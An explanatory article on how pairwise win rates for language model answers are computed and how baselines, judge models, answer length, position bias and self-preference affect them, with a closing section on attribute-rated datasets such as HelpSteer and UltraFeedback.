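# Pairwise win rates as a measure of helpfulness and factuality in language model answers

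## How a win rate is computed and what it is meant to show

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request, called a prompt. A pairwise win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge, either a person or another language model, prefers one model's answer to another's. One of the two models, the baseline, stays fixed so that readers can compare the win rates of many models. Developers publish win rates when they release models, researchers use them to show that a new training method works, and public leaderboards rank models by them or by scores derived from them.

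Win rates are appealing largely because most of what people ask a chat assistant has no answer key. No program can mark a cover letter right or wrong, but most readers can pick the better of two. A win rate turns such choices into a percentage. People commonly take a high win rate as evidence that a model is more helpful, and often that it is more accurate. Those are separate claims, and whether the win rate supports either depends on what judges respond to when they choose.

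### From prompts to a percentage

Cohere's *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model of that name, sets out a typical procedure with human judges. Annotators wrote new prompts, so that no competing model was likely to have trained on them, and Cohere kept about 800: 350 general ones, 150 that call for reasoning and 300 about computer code. Both models answered every prompt. An annotator then saw one prompt with the two answers, in shuffled order, because judges can favour an answer for its position on the screen. The annotator scored each answer separately from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect), could mark common faults, and finally chose one of five verdicts: either answer much better, either slightly better, or a tie. Cohere merged "much" and "slightly" better into a plain win and calculated

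win rate = (wins + 0.5 × ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

A win rate of 50% means the two models are level. Command A scored 50.4% against OpenAI's GPT-4o and 68.8% against Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on general prompts, and 30.7% against GPT-4.5 Preview on reasoning prompts. These percentages leave out the separate scores, the marked faults and the strength of each preference.

Half credit for a tie is a convention, and some researchers drop ties altogether, as Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) did in *Elo Uncovered*. The choice can change the win rate considerably. A model with 20 wins, 70 ties and 10 losses has a win rate of 55% with half credit and 67% without ties, because the higher figure covers only the 30 prompts on which the judge saw a difference. Ties are common. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) reports that they made up 20.4% of about 1.37 million votes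 by September 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares the answers of anonymous models.

People made the first comparisons. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues hired people to choose between model-written summaries of Reddit posts and the posters' own summaries. A model trained on such choices beat the posters' summaries 61% of the time, while a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human summaries beat them 43% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports a human win rate of 73.4% (±2 points) over its baseline for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI's researchers tested truthfulness separately, with a set of questions called TruthfulQA. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as its predecessor, GPT-3,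 but the researchers noted that it still made up facts.

Human judges are slow and expensive, and in 2023 researchers began to study systematically whether a language model could stand in for them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) found 65% agreement between GPT-4 and people, compared with 66% among people, and put the cost of 1,000 simulated judgments at $6, a fiftieth of the human price. Both papers tested the model judge against human preference. A judge that passes such a test reproduces people's choices, but the answers people prefer may still be false. Some developers report results from both kinds of judge. *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues,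 2024), for instance, gives simulated win rates along with a human win rate of 75% over an earlier multilingual model.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark with a model judge. Its 805 instructions come from five public test sets, which the AlpacaFarm team combined to resemble what visitors typed into a demonstration website. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the model behind the judge. For each instruction, the judge receives the two models' answers in random order and returns a probability, say 0.8, that the evaluated model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of the 805 probabilities, as a percentage (a later variant also corrects for answer length). The baseline scores exactly 50% against itself, and swapping the two models' roles turns a win rate of 57% into 43%.

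AlpacaEval averages the judge's probabilities, which can give a different win rate from counting its verdicts. If a judge gives a model a 0.57 probability of winning on every prompt, the average is 57%, but the model wins 100% of the verdicts.

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard-Auto (Arena-Hard) to test models on more demanding requests. They started with 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, had GPT-4 Turbo score them on seven criteria, such as specificity and the need for technical accuracy, and ended with 500. The baseline is GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. The judge model writes its own solution, then gives a verdict on a five-point scale, where a heavy loss lowers a model's score more than a narrow one. It judges each pair of answers twice, once in each order, which makes 1,000 judgments per model. A 57% win rate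 would therefore mean somewhat different things in Cohere's evaluation, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, even if all three used the same baseline.

### Sampling error

If each tie counts as half a win, a model with 52 wins, 10 ties and 38 losses on 100 prompts has a win rate of (52 + 5) / 100, or 57%. A different 100 prompts would probably have given a different figure. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) proposes treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. The true score is then the average over that population, and statistical methods can be used to estimate how far the observed score is likely to be from it.

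Each comparison contributes a score of 1, 0.5 or 0. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) gives the variance of such scores, for n comparisons, as

variance = (wins + 0.25 × ties) / n − (win rate)²

In the example, the variance is 0.545 − 0.325 = 0.220. The standard error is the square root of 0.220 / 100, or about 0.047, so a 95% interval extends about 9 points (1.96 standard errors) to either side. The true win rate could plausibly lie between 48% and 66%. Because that range includes 50%, the result does not establish that the model is better than the baseline. With the same proportions, the lower end would rise above 50% at around 175 prompts. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the margin would shrink to about 3 points and the range to 54–60%.

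Many researchers bootstrap the interval instead. They randomly draw prompts from the test set with replacement, recompute the win rate, repeat this many times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of results. *ActReview* (2026), a study of models that write peer reviews, bootstraps the same 1, 0.5 and 0 scores and treats differences under two points as trends unless other evidence supports them. With either method, the margin of error on Cohere's 150 reasoning prompts is up to 8 points, so Command A's 51.4% win rate against GPT-4o on those prompts is not evidence of a lead.

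The confidence interval accounts only for random variation in which prompts were sampled, and only if the prompts are independent. Where questions come in groups, such as several about one passage of text, Miller found that the correct standard error can be three times the simple one. The choice of judge adds another kind of error. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), 95% intervals from a single model judge with a single wording of its instructions perform reasonably at 100 comparisons, but at 2,000 they contain the true value only 78% of the time. Adding prompts narrows the interval but does not reduce the judge's bias. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects for part of this error by collecting human votes on a small share of the pairs, measuring how the model judge departs from them,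 and adjusting the win rate.

### Bradley–Terry and Elo scores

A plain win rate works when every model meets the same baseline. On Chatbot Arena the opponents vary, and a model that has mostly met weak ones would look better than it is, a problem that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes. The usual solution is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each model a strength, ξ, and picks the strengths that best predict all the recorded results together. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, write the probability that model A beats model B as

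P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξB − ξA))

The difference in strength is the natural logarithm of the odds of winning. A win rate of 57% corresponds to a difference of ln(0.57 / 0.43) = 0.28.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, rest on the same curve in other units:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((RB − RA) / 400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A win rate of 57% corresponds to 400 × log₁₀(0.57 / 0.43), or about 49 points, and the interval from the 100-prompt example runs from roughly 15 points behind the baseline to 117 ahead. In practice, Elo and Bradley–Terry differ in how they compute the scores. Classic Elo adjusts both ratings after every match, so the order of the matches affects the result. Boubdir and colleagues simulated 1,000 matches between two models and reshuffled them. When the models were close in strength, a single order could rank the weaker one higher, and the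 ratings became stable only when the researchers averaged over 100 or more orders. Chatbot Arena moved from Elo to Bradley–Terry because Bradley–Terry is better suited to statistical estimation.

For a model that has been compared with only one baseline, these conversions change only the unit. With many opponents, they also assume that each model's strength can be described by a single number, so that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A should tend to beat C. Judges who weigh several qualities at once may not follow this pattern. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that any method that reduces all the pairings to one number per model, whether by Elo or by a common baseline, loses information.

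### What a judge may be choosing between

Someone who lives at 2,000 metres asks how long to boil an egg so that the yolk stays soft. The model under test replies: "At sea level is six minutes. Where you live water boil near 93 °C, so give egg one or two minute more." The baseline replies: "Boil it for six minutes. Altitude makes no difference, since water boils at 100 °C everywhere. As you live so high up, allow extra time."

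The baseline's answer is more fluent, meaning that its language is more grammatical and natural, regardless of content. The model's answer is more factual because its statements are true, whereas the baseline's answer contains the false claim that water boils at 100 °C everywhere. The model's answer is also more coherent, meaning clear, well connected and consistent with itself, while the baseline's answer contradicts itself about whether altitude matters. Helpfulness is how well an answer does what the user asked overall, and the model's answer is more helpful because it gives the cook a time to work with. An answer can have the other three qualities without being helpful. For example, the remark that yolk begins to thicken at about 65 °C would be true, fluent and coherent, but the cook would still not know when to take the egg out.

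The model gets a win when a judge picks its answer and a loss when a judge rejects it, for example because of its grammar. The judge's reasons for the choice are not recorded.

Studies also define these qualities differently. The rating guideline in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) requires a coherent summary to be "free of English errors", which makes fluency part of coherence. Stiennon and colleagues defined accuracy as whether the statements in a summary also appear in the original post, so a summary that repeated the poster's mistake would count as accurate.

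### Ratings and claim counts as alternatives

An attribute rating is a score for one answer on one named quality. Alongside their win rates, Stiennon and colleagues collected ratings on a seven-point scale for coverage (how much of the important information a summary included), accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The models trained on human choices scored higher than the models trained by imitation on all four, with the largest gap in coverage. A win rate could not have shown where the improvement was largest. The HelpSteer datasets, which are large public collections of attribute ratings, use a scale from 0 to 4.

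Ratings are less sensitive than choices, however. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a model judge that scored answers one at a time used only about 20 distinct values and gave identical scores to 67% of pairs. When the researchers made it choose between two answers, it nearly always picked one, and the choices recovered information missing from the coarse scores. For a related reason, Chiang and colleagues asked visitors to compare answers, since a large and varied public is hard to hold to one grading scale. Pairwise choice thus picks up small differences but does not record what they consist of.

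Claim precision takes the judge's overall impression out of the matter:

claim precision = supported claims / all claims

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) split a long answer into short statements, each containing one piece of information, and checked each statement against a chosen source, in this case Wikipedia. They contrast two biographies, one with 66.7% of its statements supported and one with 10%. A rule that demanded complete accuracy would give both zero. In their tests, ChatGPT's biographies scored 58.3%.

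The measure has its own assumptions: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, the source does not contradict itself, and all claims count equally, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a wrong cause of death. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, keeps these assumptions. Claim precision also ignores what an answer leaves out, so a model can raise it by making fewer claims or declining to answer. ChatGPT declined on 14.2% of the prompts, and the average omits those cases. A judge who wanted a biography would probably count a refusal as a loss. Claim precision and win rate can therefore move in opposite directions without any change in what the model knows.

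Model judges can also be given a reference solution to help them check facts. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten mathematics questions, showing it the answers in both orders. It accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials without a reference solution, and in 3 of 20 with one.

### Two models with the same win rate

Imagine 100 factual questions, of which the baseline answers 70 correctly, and a judge who never misses an error. When only one of two answers is correct, the judge always prefers it. When both are correct or both are wrong, the judge goes by presentation. Two invented models, one careful and one polished, could then produce these results against the baseline:

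| | Careful model | Polished model |
|---|---|---|
| Wins because only the model was correct | 24 | 6 |
| Wins on presentation | 28 | 46 |
| Ties | 10 | 10 |
| Losses on presentation | 34 | 17 |
| Losses because only the baseline was correct | 4 | 21 |
| **Win rate** | **57%** | **57%** |
| **Correct answers (baseline: 70)** | **90** | **55** |

Both models have 52 wins, 10 ties and 38 losses against the baseline, which is a win rate of 57% when a tie counts as half a win. Both therefore score 0.28 above the baseline in Bradley–Terry terms and 49 points above it in Elo. Yet one makes a third as many mistakes as the baseline, while the other makes 50% more. A larger test would estimate the win rate more precisely but would still not show this difference.

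This judge is also unrealistically good at spotting errors. A judge who missed some would decide more comparisons on presentation, where the polished model does far better, so the polished model's win rate would probably rise and the careful model's would fall. Dubois and colleagues use Chatbot Arena's votes as their standard, but they acknowledge that internet users may focus more on surface features than on qualities such as factuality.

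Cohere's figures for Command A suggest how much presentation may affect win rates with trained annotators. The last phase of the model's training, called "polishing", aimed at its writing style and at human preferences. After this phase, its human win rate against GPT-4o rose from 43.2% to 50.4% on general prompts, from 41.4% to 51.4% on reasoning and from 30.0% to 46.8% on code. Polishing also restored some abilities that the earlier merging of several specialised models had weakened. The gain may therefore come partly from better content as well as better style, and the win rates alone don't show how much each contributed.

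## How the baseline, the judge and answer length change the number

Cohere's polishing phase changed the model. Researchers have also kept the models fixed to find out how much a win rate depends on the measuring procedure. They varied one thing at a time: answer length, the baseline model, the judge model, and whether the judge compares two answers or scores each one alone. Most of this work uses language models as judges because it takes hundreds of thousands of verdicts.

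### Answer length

Dubois and colleagues tested how much a developer could raise an AlpacaEval win rate just by asking for longer answers. They ran several models with the usual prompts, with a request to answer in as much detail as possible, and with a request to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information. They used the same judge throughout. The table gives win rates in per cent, before and after the length correction described below.

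| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Standard | Standard, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. Claude 2.1 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 were level under ordinary prompts, but Claude would have led by more than eight points if a developer had asked only Claude for detail.

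The correction is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, fitted to the judge's verdicts. For a model m, the baseline b and an instruction x, it takes this form:

P(m wins) = logistic[(θm − θb) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψm − ψb) × γx]

Here logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the same curve that underlies Bradley–Terry scores. The first term, θm − θb, is the model's general advantage over the baseline. The second term is the effect of length, where d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how strongly the verdicts on this model depend on length. The tanh function flattens out, so extra length has diminishing returns. Its value is 0.76 for an answer one standard deviation longer and 0.96 for one two standard deviations longer, and it never exceeds 1. In the third term, γx is how hard the instruction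 is for the baseline, and ψm − ψb is how much the model's advantage varies with that difficulty. This term allows for a baseline that is, say, much better at code than at anything else.

The length-controlled win rate is the average of the fitted probabilities over all 805 instructions with the length term set to zero. For example, a hypothetical model might have a general advantage of −0.20 and a φ of 0.63. If its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, length adds 0.63 × 0.76 = 0.48. Ignoring the instruction term, the total is 0.28, which corresponds to a 57% chance of winning. Setting the length term to zero lowers the total to −0.20 and the chance to 45%.

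Dubois and colleagues estimated the difficulty of the instructions once, from all models together, and the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a model does not change the scores already published. They also put a small penalty on φ to stop developers from raising a model's corrected win rate by cutting short its answers to prompts it handles badly. Those short answers would coincide with losses, and the regression would attribute the losses to length. The penalty makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first.

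After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's range narrowed to 41.9–51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where 1 means an identical order, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The June 2023 GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, climbed 20 places. The largest falls were among open models trained on human preferences, which fits the suspicion that some developers had been exploiting the judge's preference for longer answers. The correction made much less difference for Claude 2.1, whose win rate still rose by 12 points between concise and detailed answers, compared with 15 points before.

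Some of that remaining difference may be deserved. In the example of the egg at 2,000 metres, the advice to add a minute or two lengthens the answer, but the cook needs it. The regression does not separate padding from useful detail, so if a model writes more because it covers more, setting the length term to zero removes part of a real advantage in helpfulness. The higher correlation with Chatbot Arena does not resolve this, because the public may favour long answers too (Chatbot Arena has since introduced its own style correction). Dubois and colleagues originally left length uncorrected in AlpacaEval because people in the data they had analysed showed a similar preference for long answers.

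Soumik, in *Judging the Judges*, tried to separate the effect of length from that of completeness, using five newer judges. When one answer was an expanded version of the other, two Gemini models and a Llama model favoured the longer one, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one. A length correction fitted to one judge's verdicts may therefore be wrong for another's. When one answer was truncated, all five judges chose the complete one in 88–100% of cases, so they do notice missing content.

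Formatting had a larger effect than length for some of these judges, which mostly chose answers with markdown, such as headings and bulleted lists, over plain prose. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) reports that researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University reversed 39.4% of GPT-4o's choices by rewriting answers as comprehensive lists, and 36.6% by changing their length. Changing length can reverse many of GPT-4o's choices even if it favors neither longer nor shorter answers on average, as long as the reversals go in both directions. AlpacaEval's correction doesn't adjust for formatting, and correcting for such biases barely changes how well rankings match accuracy on questions with known answers.

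### The choice of baseline

A single baseline reduces the number of comparisons needed. Comparing 22 models with one another takes 231 pairings, while comparing one of them with all the others takes 21. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much accuracy this loses. They had five judge models compare every pair among 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard's second version, which contains 500 demanding practical requests and 250 creative writing tasks. This took 866,250 comparisons. Each judge's comparisons gave a reference ranking. The researchers then used each model in turn as the sole baseline and checked how closely the resulting ranking matched the reference.

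With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a model from the middle of the field. Win rates against it put only about 5 of the 231 pairs of models in the wrong order. The worst baseline was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, with about 21 pairs in the wrong order. Llama 4 Maverick, near the bottom, was almost as bad. The same pattern appeared with the other judges and on AlpacaEval's prompts.

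Extreme baselines do badly because they produce the same verdict too often. On roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model. If two models both lose to the baseline on a prompt, the result doesn't show which of them is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models when their verdicts against the baseline differ. Averaged over all pairs of models, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the baseline, and 61% with o3 Mini, the highest share of any model.

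This has a large effect on how many prompts a benchmark needs. If the better of two models comes out ahead on 55% of the prompts where their verdicts differ, a researcher needs 617 of these informative prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That requires about 1,010 prompts in total with o3 Mini as the baseline and 1,370 with o3, both more than the benchmark contains. If the better model comes out ahead 60% of the time, the totals fall to 251 and 341. These requirements apply when two models have each been compared only with the baseline. A test large enough to show that a model with a 57% win rate beats the baseline can still be too small to show that it is better than a model with a 54% win rate.

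Switching from the best baseline to the worst lowered the correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. When each judge compared all pairs, the best judge's correlation was 0.18 higher than the worst judge's. Even these all-pairs rankings put 24% to 33% of model pairs in the opposite order from the human ranking. A good baseline brings a ranking closer to the judge's full ranking, which can still differ greatly from people's preferences.

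Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against using an outside baseline for three models or fewer, since comparing all pairs then takes no more judgments. When the aim is to compare every model with a particular one, such as a model trained with a new method, they recommend making that model the baseline and drawing no conclusions about other pairs. For leaderboards they suggest a middling model, chosen after a small trial. With at least eight models, ten prompts were enough to predict the share of informative prompts well. What counts as middling changes as models improve. AlpacaEval's baseline dates from November 2023, and current models would probably beat it so often that their win rates would bunch near 100%.

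### Non-transitive preferences

Ranking models by their win rates against a single baseline assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats the baseline and the baseline beats B, then A beats B. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on AlpacaEval's prompts. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, verdicts were non-transitive on 4.0% of prompts for three models of clearly different strength and on 8.5% for three models of similar strength. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker judge, they were non-transitive on 21–23% of prompts, regardless of how close the models were in strength.

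Averaged over all prompts, these inconsistencies mostly cancelled out. When GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair in both orders, Xu and colleagues found no case among 20 models where A beat B overall, B beat C and C beat A. But rankings still changed with the baseline. For example, suppose A beats the baseline 60% of the time, B beats it 57% of the time, and B beats A 52% of the time. There is no cycle, but a leaderboard built on that baseline would rank A above B. This could happen if the baseline makes many factual errors, which give the more accurate model A an edge, while A and B are both usually right and the judge chooses between them on presentation.

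Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the results. In their tests, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964. They also propose a tournament with fewer comparisons, which matches each new model with opponents of similar estimated strength. On a leaderboard of 20 models, each new model then needs 5 opponents instead of 19. Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that judges violate transitivity on individual prompts but consider a single baseline workable for leaderboards, because averaging over hundreds of prompts removes much of the inconsistency.

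How serious the violations are also depends on which kinds one counts. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six small judge models rank school texts by readability and student essays by quality. They found almost no complete cycles. Nearly all the violations involved ties, where the judge could not separate A from B or B from C but did prefer A to C. A judge that can detect large differences but not small ones would behave this way without having contradictory preferences.

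### Swapping the judge

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judge models re-decide 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine models. The comparisons dated from 2025, and in each one a member of the public had already voted for one of the two answers. Han and Kim's preregistered hypotheses included the prediction that the judges would broadly reproduce the voters' ranking even if they disagreed on many single comparisons. The judges reproduced the ranking less closely than predicted. Of the 36 possible pairs of models, each judge ranked between 2 and 15 in the opposite order from the voters.

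| Judge | Model pairs ranked in the opposite order from voters (of 36) | Same verdict in both answer orders | Lean towards its own provider's models, compared with voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2 | 85.8% | +19 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 83.0% | −14 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 89.4% | +17 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | 87.6% | +13 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15 | 78.5% | −4 points |

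GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may explain its poor showing. Han and Kim also dropped a sixth judge for practical reasons after seeing part of the results. Even without Luna, the typical agreement between rankings was just below the threshold they had set.

Collecting more verdicts did not make up for a poorly matched judge. The voters had a clear favourite in 23 pairs of models. Haiku and Flash-Lite each identified it in 22 of them, usually with as few as 25 verdicts per pair. Luna's verdicts did not settle on the voters' favourite in 16 of the 23, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair. Confirming a result with a judge from another company helped only to a limited extent. Requiring a second judge to agree removed most of Luna's wrong conclusions, but left a conclusion on only 8 of the 23 pairs. Haiku and Flash-Lite made the same single mistake, so checking one against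 the other did not reveal it.

A judge can also disagree with voters for good reasons. The two larger Claude models agreed with voters less than the smaller Haiku did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation, though they cannot test this with their data. If they are right, the judge that best predicts public votes may be worse at judging factuality.

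Another option is a panel of judges, but in Han and Kim's study a majority vote of all five put 4 pairs in the wrong order, which was worse than the best two judges alone. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the Bradley–Terry model to give some judges more weight. For each judge, it divides the difference in strength between two answers by a number, σ, that is larger when the judge's verdicts are noisier. It estimates σ from the verdicts alone, without human labels. This outperformed simple averaging on standard datasets of rated text. But the method gives more weight to judges whose verdicts fit a common ranking, and those verdicts don't necessarily match the ones people would give. In Han and Kim's table, Opus was the most consistent judge when the answers changed places, but its ranking of the models was less like the voters' ranking than Haiku's was.

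### Position bias and close calls

Many judges favour either the first or the second answer. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 0.70 probability of being better when A comes first, but only 0.40 when B comes first. Without position bias, the two probabilities would be equal. Qian and colleagues correct for this by averaging them, which gives 0.55. AlpacaEval's single random order leads to the same average over many prompts, but with more noise. Xu and colleagues found that judging both orders worked better for strong judges. Han and Kim counted a comparison as a tie when the two orders produced different winners, so their judges tied on 12–22% of comparisons, although every voter had picked a winner. Counting each tie as half a win pulls win rates towards 50%.

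Brocai and Becker argue that the common practice of treating such reversals as a sign of a bad judge is misleading, because reversals occur mainly between texts of similar quality, where mistakes matter little for the overall ranking. On the school texts, for example, GPT-5.4 mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. The small model Gemma-3-4B was consistent on only 22% of all pairs, yet its final ranking matched the teachers' about as well as that of GPT-5.4 nano, which was consistent on 78%. Across the six judges and two sets of texts, the accuracy of the ranking correlated at 0.90 with consistency on distant pairs and at 0.56 with consistency on all pairs, though the second correlation was not statistically significant with so few data points.

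These results come from texts that people had already rated, so the researchers knew how far apart the ratings of any two texts were. The argument is less reassuring for a developer whose new model is only slightly better than the baseline, because many of the comparisons may be close, and a judge that cannot decide close comparisons cannot detect the improvement.

### Self-preference

A judge that favours answers from its own model family can give one company's models an advantage over another's. Arena (2026), the company behind Chatbot Arena, reported in September that model judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. According to Han and Kim's summary of the analysis, twelve models judged 1,460 comparisons, and most also favoured models from their own family. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Han and Kim's own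 results are more mixed. Three of their judges tended to favour their own provider's models, Haiku tended to favour other providers' models, and Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's. The Opus and Sonnet judges ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth of nine models, while voters had ranked it seventh.

A judge that often picks its own answers may be picking the better ones. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) tested this on questions in mathematics, factual knowledge and code, where the researchers could check which answers were right. Much of the self-preference of capable models was justified, but it remained harmful when the judge's own answer was wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) questions even some of those cases. A judge may choose its own wrong answer because the problem is too hard for it, and might just as readily choose the same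 kind of wrong answer from another model. Once the researchers allowed for this, only 51% of the initial findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

Some bias does seem to remain when judges' scores are compared with expert ratings. *Play Favorites* (2025) collected expert ratings of nine models' answers to almost 600 prompts and used the same models as judges. Its statistical model accounts for some judges giving every model higher scores than other judges do, and it still showed judges favouring their own answers and those of related models. GPT-4 Turbo is both judge and baseline in AlpacaEval, so any self-preference would lower the win rates of all other models, though probably least for its close relatives.

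### Comparing two answers or scoring each alone

Researchers can have a judge score each answer separately and pick the one with the higher score as the winner, instead of showing it both answers at once. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested both formats with judges released in 2023 and 2024. One of their two test sets, LLMBar-Adversarial, contains 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks good but does not. On this set, separate scoring was more accurate for all five judges. GPT-4o mini chose the right answer 78% of the time with separate scoring and 68% with direct comparison, while the gap for the stronger GPT-4o was 2 points.

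Jeong and colleagues read the explanations that judges gave for 100 wrong choices and found that 64 correctly described the flaws in the answer the judge then preferred. They suggest that placing two answers side by side draws attention to surface features, much as an interviewer may favour the more fluent of two candidates over the more skilled.

Their other test set used ordinary answers from MT-Bench, with human preferences as the standard. On this set, four of the five judges agreed with people more often when comparing answers directly than when scoring them. GPT-4o agreed 69% of the time when comparing and 52% when scoring. Part of this reversal may come from how the researchers handled ties. On MT-Bench they used the judge's raw scores, which are often equal, but on the adversarial set they used finer scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each possible mark.

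*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* supports that explanation. Its judge, GPT-5, scored answers so coarsely that 59.8% of 7,000 pairs tied, but only 3.9% tied when it compared the two answers directly. In 3,662 of the pairs with tied scores, the reference ratings favoured one answer, and direct comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 66% when the two answers were close to 94% when they were far apart. For picking the better answer of each pair, separate scores achieved 21% of the possible improvement over random choice, and direct comparison achieved 61%. The set included 500 easy pairs with one deliberately bad answer, which inflated both figures. Direct comparison also did not always do better when the judge had to choose among four answers.

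The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Direct comparison helps when the alternative is a coarse score and neither answer is designed to mislead, but it does harm when the worse answer is more attractive. Jeong and colleagues give the example of a friendly reply with the wrong derivative competing with the bare correct expression. The second case matters more for factuality, because a confident, well-written falsehood is attractive despite being the worse answer.

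Jeong and colleagues also tried a combination in which the judge writes an assessment of each answer alone, then chooses between them with both assessments in view. This raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 68% to 78%, the same as with separate scoring, but its agreement with people on the ordinary pairs fell from 67% to 64%.

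## What datasets of rated attributes measure

A model judge that scores answers one at a time usually gives each a single mark for overall quality. In several large public datasets, people, or in one case a language model, scored each answer on separate qualities. Researchers can use these ratings to calculate how closely helpfulness correlates with correctness, coherence or length, which suggests what a judge may be responding to when it chooses between two answers. However, developers built the datasets to train models, and both the wording of their guidelines and the ratings they discarded affect what the correlations mean.

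### How researchers collected the ratings

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the first of these datasets, usually called Open Assistant. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote both sides of conversations between a user and an assistant, in 35 languages. They ranked competing replies from best to worst and scored messages on five-point scales for quality, creativity, humour, helpfulness, violence and rudeness, but not for truth or coherence.

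Wang, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA found factual errors, incoherence and padding when they used Open Assistant to train models, so they collected their own ratings in *HelpSteer* (2023). They started with 10,459 prompts, many of which included a long text to summarise, rewrite or search for information. One NVIDIA model wrote four answers to each prompt. About 200 annotators in the United States, who had taken an English test and a training course, scored each answer separately from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Complexity is how much education or expertise the language requires, and verbosity is how wordy the answer is for what the user asked. Neither measures quality. *ORBIT* (2026), which uses HelpSteer to test a method for steering models, makes this point about verbosity. The final dataset has 37,120 rated answers.

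*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 instead of human annotators. Four models from a pool of 17 answered each of 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. GPT-4 then read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (whether an answer expresses uncertainty where it should) and helpfulness, giving a reason for each score. This produced about a million scores. Wang and colleagues were reluctant to trust such ratings because people had not checked them.

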